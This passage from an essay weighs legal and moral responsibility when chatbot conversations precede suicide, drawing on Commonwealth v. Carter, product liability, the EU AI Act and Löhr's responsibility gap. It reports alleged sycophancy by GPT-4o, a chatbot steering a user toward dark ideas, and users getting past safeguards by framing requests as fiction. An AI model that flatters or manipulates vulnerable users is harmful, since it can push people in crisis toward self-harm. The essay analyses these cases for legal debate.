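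Comparing distressed users only with distressed non-users would remove the error in this example, since 12 in 10,000 people in each group come to harm. But distress varies in severity, and people who confide in a chatbot may be worse off than distressed non-users in ways that surveys don't measure.

Techdirt also argues that suicide is too poorly understood for anyone to blame a chatbot confidently. It cites a review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. Psychiatrists lose patients who showed no sign of danger, and people can decide to attempt suicide very suddenly. Even these specialists often don't know whether a person would have lived without the chatbot.

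Unpredictability is a good reason to distrust simple stories, but an event that no one could predict can still have an identifiable cause. Doctors cannot tell which smokers will get lung cancer, yet they know that smoking causes it. Some cases also leave an unusually detailed record, because a chatbot's logs can contain what the person wrote in their last few hours and every reply, whereas a psychiatrist may never learn what a patient was thinking in that time. Techdirt itself accepts that some exchanges with a chatbot could make a crisis worse.

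One reader who commented on the article went further and argued that ChatGPT cannot encourage anything. The reader said that if someone let a coin toss decide whether they lived, nobody would think of suing the US Mint. The comparison is a reason against blaming the chatbot itself, but it leaves out what the plaintiffs complain about. A coin does not respond to what a person has confided, and the Mint does not adjust its coins to land the way people like. If training made ChatGPT agree more often because people rated agreement highly, its maker had some influence over what it said.

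### The user's part in the exchange

A chatbot's replies depend on everything the user has written, so the user helps steer the conversation. Gyges notes that users can trick some models into dropping their safeguards by claiming to be asking for a story, and that safeguards also tend to fail in very long chats. OpenAI's defense against the Raines relies partly on the claim that Adam got around the safeguards.

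The Habib complaint, by contrast, alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophical mentor and introduced dark ideas he had not asked about. His father said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. That count shows a preoccupation, but not whether Mathias or ChatGPT kept returning to it.

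An expert witness could take an early point in the transcript and generate the next reply a few hundred times, using the same model, instructions and stored memories. If most of the replies took the conversation in the same harmful direction, the chatbot already tended that way. If hardly any did until the user had pressed for several turns, the user did more to lead it there. This would be evidence about what produced the replies, but not about their effect on the user.

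A user who steers the conversation is not solely responsible for the harm. A bartender should refuse to keep serving a drunk customer, even though the customer orders every drink. Similarly, a safeguard meant for people in crisis should work even when they push against it, as they may well do. A California jury can account for both the user's and the company's conduct by dividing fault in percentages. If it set damages at $1 million and found the user 30% at fault, the company would pay $700,000. Juries also judge a child's conduct by what they would expect of a child of that age.

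### Which legal routes need an intending speaker

*Commonwealth v. Carter* is the best-known American case about a person who urged someone else to die. Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in Massachusetts in 2014. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

The prosecution had to prove that Carter acted recklessly, in the face of an obvious risk of serious harm, and that her conduct caused Roy's death. It did not have to prove that she wanted him to die. She had urged him on for days, but the trial judge did not find that those messages caused his death, because Roy had since become frightened and broken off the attempt. The judge convicted her because she then told him by phone to continue, knowing that he was afraid, and did not call for help. Her earlier messages encouraged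 him in the content sense, but that was not enough to convict her. The courts also did not accept that Roy's own final act cleared her.

If a chatbot had produced the same words, nobody would have been in Carter's position, because a chatbot is not a legal person and its developers would not have known that Roy existed. Lawsuits against AI companies therefore rely mostly on product liability and negligence law.

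| Legal route | What the plaintiff must show, besides the harm | Does anyone have to intend anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defective product or missing warning that caused the harm | No |
| Negligence | A duty of care, and a failure to take reasonable care that caused the harm | No |
| Misleading claims about safety | Statements by the company that were likely to mislead | Usually not |
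| Deliberately encouraging suicide | A deliberate act of aiding, advising or encouraging | Yes, a person or company |
| Involuntary manslaughter, as in *Carter* | Reckless conduct that caused the death | Someone must act deliberately, but need not want the death |

None of these routes requires the chatbot to intend anything. Where the law does ask about intention, plaintiffs have to show that the company had it. Shamblin's parents, for example, allege that OpenAI deliberately aided, advised or encouraged suicide through ChatGPT's design (McGuireWoods, 2025). This looks like one of the hardest claims to prove, because a company can want people to keep chatting, and even design its product recklessly, without intending anyone's death.

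Strict product liability depends least on anyone's state of mind, but it applies only to products. Courts have typically seen software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will extend this liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. Google has argued in another case that a chatbot's constantly changing outputs are a poor fit for product liability, as Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

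A plaintiff must also identify the defect, which is difficult when no programmer wrote the reply. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that nobody knows precisely why such a system produces one word rather than another. But people can test a machine without understanding every part of it, as they do in car crash tests. Gyges argues that safer designs were clearly possible, because competitors' models and OpenAI's own later model, GPT-5, were less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model in most of these cases. OpenAI could reply that many users loved GPT-4o's manner and protested when the company tried to withdraw it, so removing the flattery would have removed part of what they wanted. That popularity explains why a company would build such a model, but it is a weak defense for a dangerous product.

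Negligence claims depend less on the word "product". In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Social media companies can often rely on Section 230, an American law that protects websites from claims over what other people post. AI companies may try to use it too, but a chatbot's reply to Maya is not another user's post.

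### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only when the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

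The phrase "or the effect" means that a regulator does not have to prove that anyone aimed to distort behavior. An introductory passage of the Act adds that the company need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, since a technique that nobody chose is hard to describe as purposeful. But the European Commission interprets the word broadly in its 2025 guidelines, and accepts that a system might learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it. On that reading, the ban covers something close to the function sense of "encourage", in which a text appears partly because of the effect such texts tend to have.

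The ban would probably not cover the reply to Maya. "Go for it" may have been bad advice, but two sentences of praise hardly impair anyone's ability to decide. The ban would be much more likely to cover a chatbot that learned to recognize vulnerable users and hide the drawbacks of a harmful choice from them. The Act also refers to the behavior of groups, so evidence that a chatbot harms people on average would be more useful to a regulator than to a grieving family.

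### Löhr's responsibility gap

A company can compensate someone for a dangerous product without anyone having answered for what the chatbot told them. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a new kind of responsibility gap. The older examples are self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which can do damage for which it seems that nobody is to blame. With chatbots, what is missing is somebody who owes the hearer something for having spoken. The argument runs roughly as follows:

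1. Assertions, promises and orders always create commitments and entitlements between a speaker and a hearer.
2. Treating the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for someone else does not explain who has these commitments.
3. The chatbot itself therefore seems the best candidate for the responsibility.
4. But a chatbot cannot be responsible in the sense in which we now use the word.
5. So either chatbots do not really speak, or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility.

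The second step is too strong for some chatbots. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterward. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. Moffatt could hold the airline to the chatbot's words without the tribunal having to decide whether the chatbot could speak.

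Löhr's argument fits Maya's case better, because no company had agreed to take responsibility for the reply. If her bakery fails, she might show that the company should have tested whether its chatbot praises weak plans, but that would not mean anyone owed her an explanation.

Accepting that chatbots do not speak seems to have fewer drawbacks. It implies that nobody broke a commitment to Maya, because nobody had made one, but the company could still be at fault for selling a product that so easily seems to make commitments. We could broaden responsibility to include a chatbot because it gives reasons and withdraws mistakes when challenged, but it cannot pay damages, and a company might welcome another party to blame.

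Under both options, the company still has a duty to take precautions. A toy maker must keep small parts away from toddlers whether or not its talking doll really talks, and an AI company can test long conversations, warn parents and stop a dangerous chat without first settling what a speech act is. People will disagree about which precautions are reasonable. Gyges compares a chatbot to a private notebook, a messaging service and a therapist, each of which carries different expectations of privacy. A company that alerts someone when a user writes about suicide may save a life, but some users, including a few who may have nobody else to tell, will stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about the alerts.
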